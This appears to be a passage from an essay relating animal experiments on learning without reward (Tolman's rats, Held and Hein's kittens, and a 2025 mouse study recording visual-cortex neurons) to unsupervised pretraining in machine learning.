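Animals take in continuous streams of sights, which don't contain written answers as text can. In the classic experiment on learning without reward, from 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put rats into a maze once a day for 17 days. One group found food in the goal box every time, and its errors fell steadily, according to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook summary. A second group never found food and improved only a little.

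A third group found the box empty for ten days and got its first meal there on day 11. On day 12, after one rewarded trial, these rats did as well as the group that had had eleven, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout during the unrewarded days but had no reason to show it until there was food.

The result is a clear success on the two-stage test, though the benefit depends on the measure. The first stage reduced the number of rewarded trials needed by a factor of eleven, but it did not reduce the total number of trips through the maze, since both groups needed the same number of days.

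The rats also weren't learning passively, because they chose every turn and felt themselves make it. They had the actions as well as the observations and lacked only the reward. The nearest equivalent among the Atari experiments is Schwarzer and colleagues' SGI, which learned from recorded actions without rewards. Such an animal can learn where each turn leads. The table of expected visits that Ghosh and colleagues approximate would then be nearly complete before any food appeared, and one meal would be enough to determine the value of every junction.

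The ten days also may not have been entirely free of reward. Even the rats that never ate in the maze got slightly better at it, possibly because getting out was itself a reward.

### Two kittens, one set of legs

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein tried to remove an animal's actions while preserving what it saw. They raised kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs into a lit carousel with a striped wall. One kitten wore a harness and walked about freely. The other sat in a gondola at the opposite end of a beam, which moved it whenever the first kitten moved. Both kittens therefore saw much the same thing at the same time, but only the first controlled the movement.

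The kittens that had walked developed normal visually guided behaviour. They put out their paws when an experimenter lowered them towards a table, and they avoided the deep side of a visual cliff, a glass sheet over an apparent drop. The kittens that had ridden in the gondola did neither reliably.

The hypothesis is that a passive observer will need less practice when it starts to act. The kittens were tested before they had any practice, so their failure doesn't show whether watching reduced the amount they needed. Readers often take it as proof that one can't learn to see by watching. But a world model trained on video alone would fail in the same way, because it hasn't learned what its motor commands do, and that wouldn't show that the video was useless.

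Held and Hein then let the passive kittens loose in a lit room, and after two days they behaved normally. The hours in the gondola may have given them a head start, or any kitten raised in the dark might have caught up as fast. Testing this would require a third kitten, kept in the dark without ever riding the carousel and released on the same day, but the experiment used only pairs.

The gondola may even have done harm. The riding kitten could still move, but nothing it saw depended on its movements. An animal in that position might reasonably conclude that moving its legs has no effect on what it sees, and would then have to unlearn this. Someone watching television is in a similar but milder situation. I don't know of a way to tell from this experiment whether the kittens lacked knowledge or had learned the wrong thing.

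### Mice in unrewarded corridors

Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, ran an experiment much closer to the machine-learning one and recorded brain activity during it. Mice with their heads held still ran on a floating ball between screens that showed a virtual corridor four metres long. The walls were covered in textures cropped from photographs, such as leaves, rocks or bricks. In the main task, one texture signalled that water was available and another that it was not, and mice showed that they could tell the two apart by licking only in the corridor with the first texture.

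The test of pretraining used three groups of mice. Eleven ran through the textured corridors for ten days without any reward, seven did the same in corridors with plain striped gratings on the walls, and five spent no time in the corridors before training. All of them then trained on the task for five days. They got free water on the first day, and on the other four days they got water only if they licked in the right zone.

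The mice that had seen the textures learned much faster. On its first day of active training, one of them began by licking everywhere but stopped licking in the unrewarded corridor after about ten trials. Mice from the other two groups could not distinguish the corridors that day. By the fifth day, all three groups did well, so pretraining sped up learning but did not improve the final score. The groups ran similar numbers of trials and licked in similar places, so it is unlikely that the pretrained mice were just more motivated.

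The gratings are a good control because the mice that saw them spent as long on the ball and in front of the screens as the first group, so familiarity with the apparatus can't explain the difference. The first group's advantage came from seeing those particular textures.

The recordings suggest what it was. In separate groups, Zhong and colleagues tracked between 20,000 and 90,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex, and scored how well each one separated two corridors:

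d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₁/2 + σ₂/2)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the neuron's average activity in the two corridors, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. After training on the task, many more neurons in a set of areas towards the middle of the brain had a d′ above 0.3 or below −0.3. The same change appeared in mice that had run through the same corridors without ever getting water, although neuroscientists would normally attribute it to learning the task. It did not appear in mice that had seen only gratings.

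The cortex learned to distinguish images even when the distinction had no use. Two crops from the same photograph of leaves at first produced similar activity, but with exposure the patterns became less similar in both rewarded and unrewarded mice. We would expect this from a system that encodes its input more efficiently, and it would be useful in an encoder whose later task is unknown.

One signal did depend on reward, and it appeared only in mice that had trained on the task. In areas further forward, some of their neurons became active in the rewarded corridor, grew more active in anticipation of water, and fell silent when it came. This is much like an agent that builds its representation from observation and then learns a value on top of it, which is roughly what the frozen-encoder experiments attempted.

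I think the mouse study is the best evidence from animals that exposure without reward speeds up later learning from reward. However, each mouse trained on the same pair of textures it had already seen, which is like watching footage of an Atari game before playing that same game. The groups were small, and most mice had weeks or months of visual experience before they first saw a corridor. The recordings also don't identify the learning rule, so the cortex may have been compressing, predicting, or doing something with no counterpart in the models.

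The mice were also not fully passive. The corridor moved only while the mouse ran, always at 60 centimetres a second regardless of the mouse's speed, and the mouse could not turn. This gave the mice more control than the kitten in the gondola and much less than Tolman's rats. Zhong and colleagues did not try connecting one mouse's screens to another mouse's ball, which would have shown whether this control made any difference.
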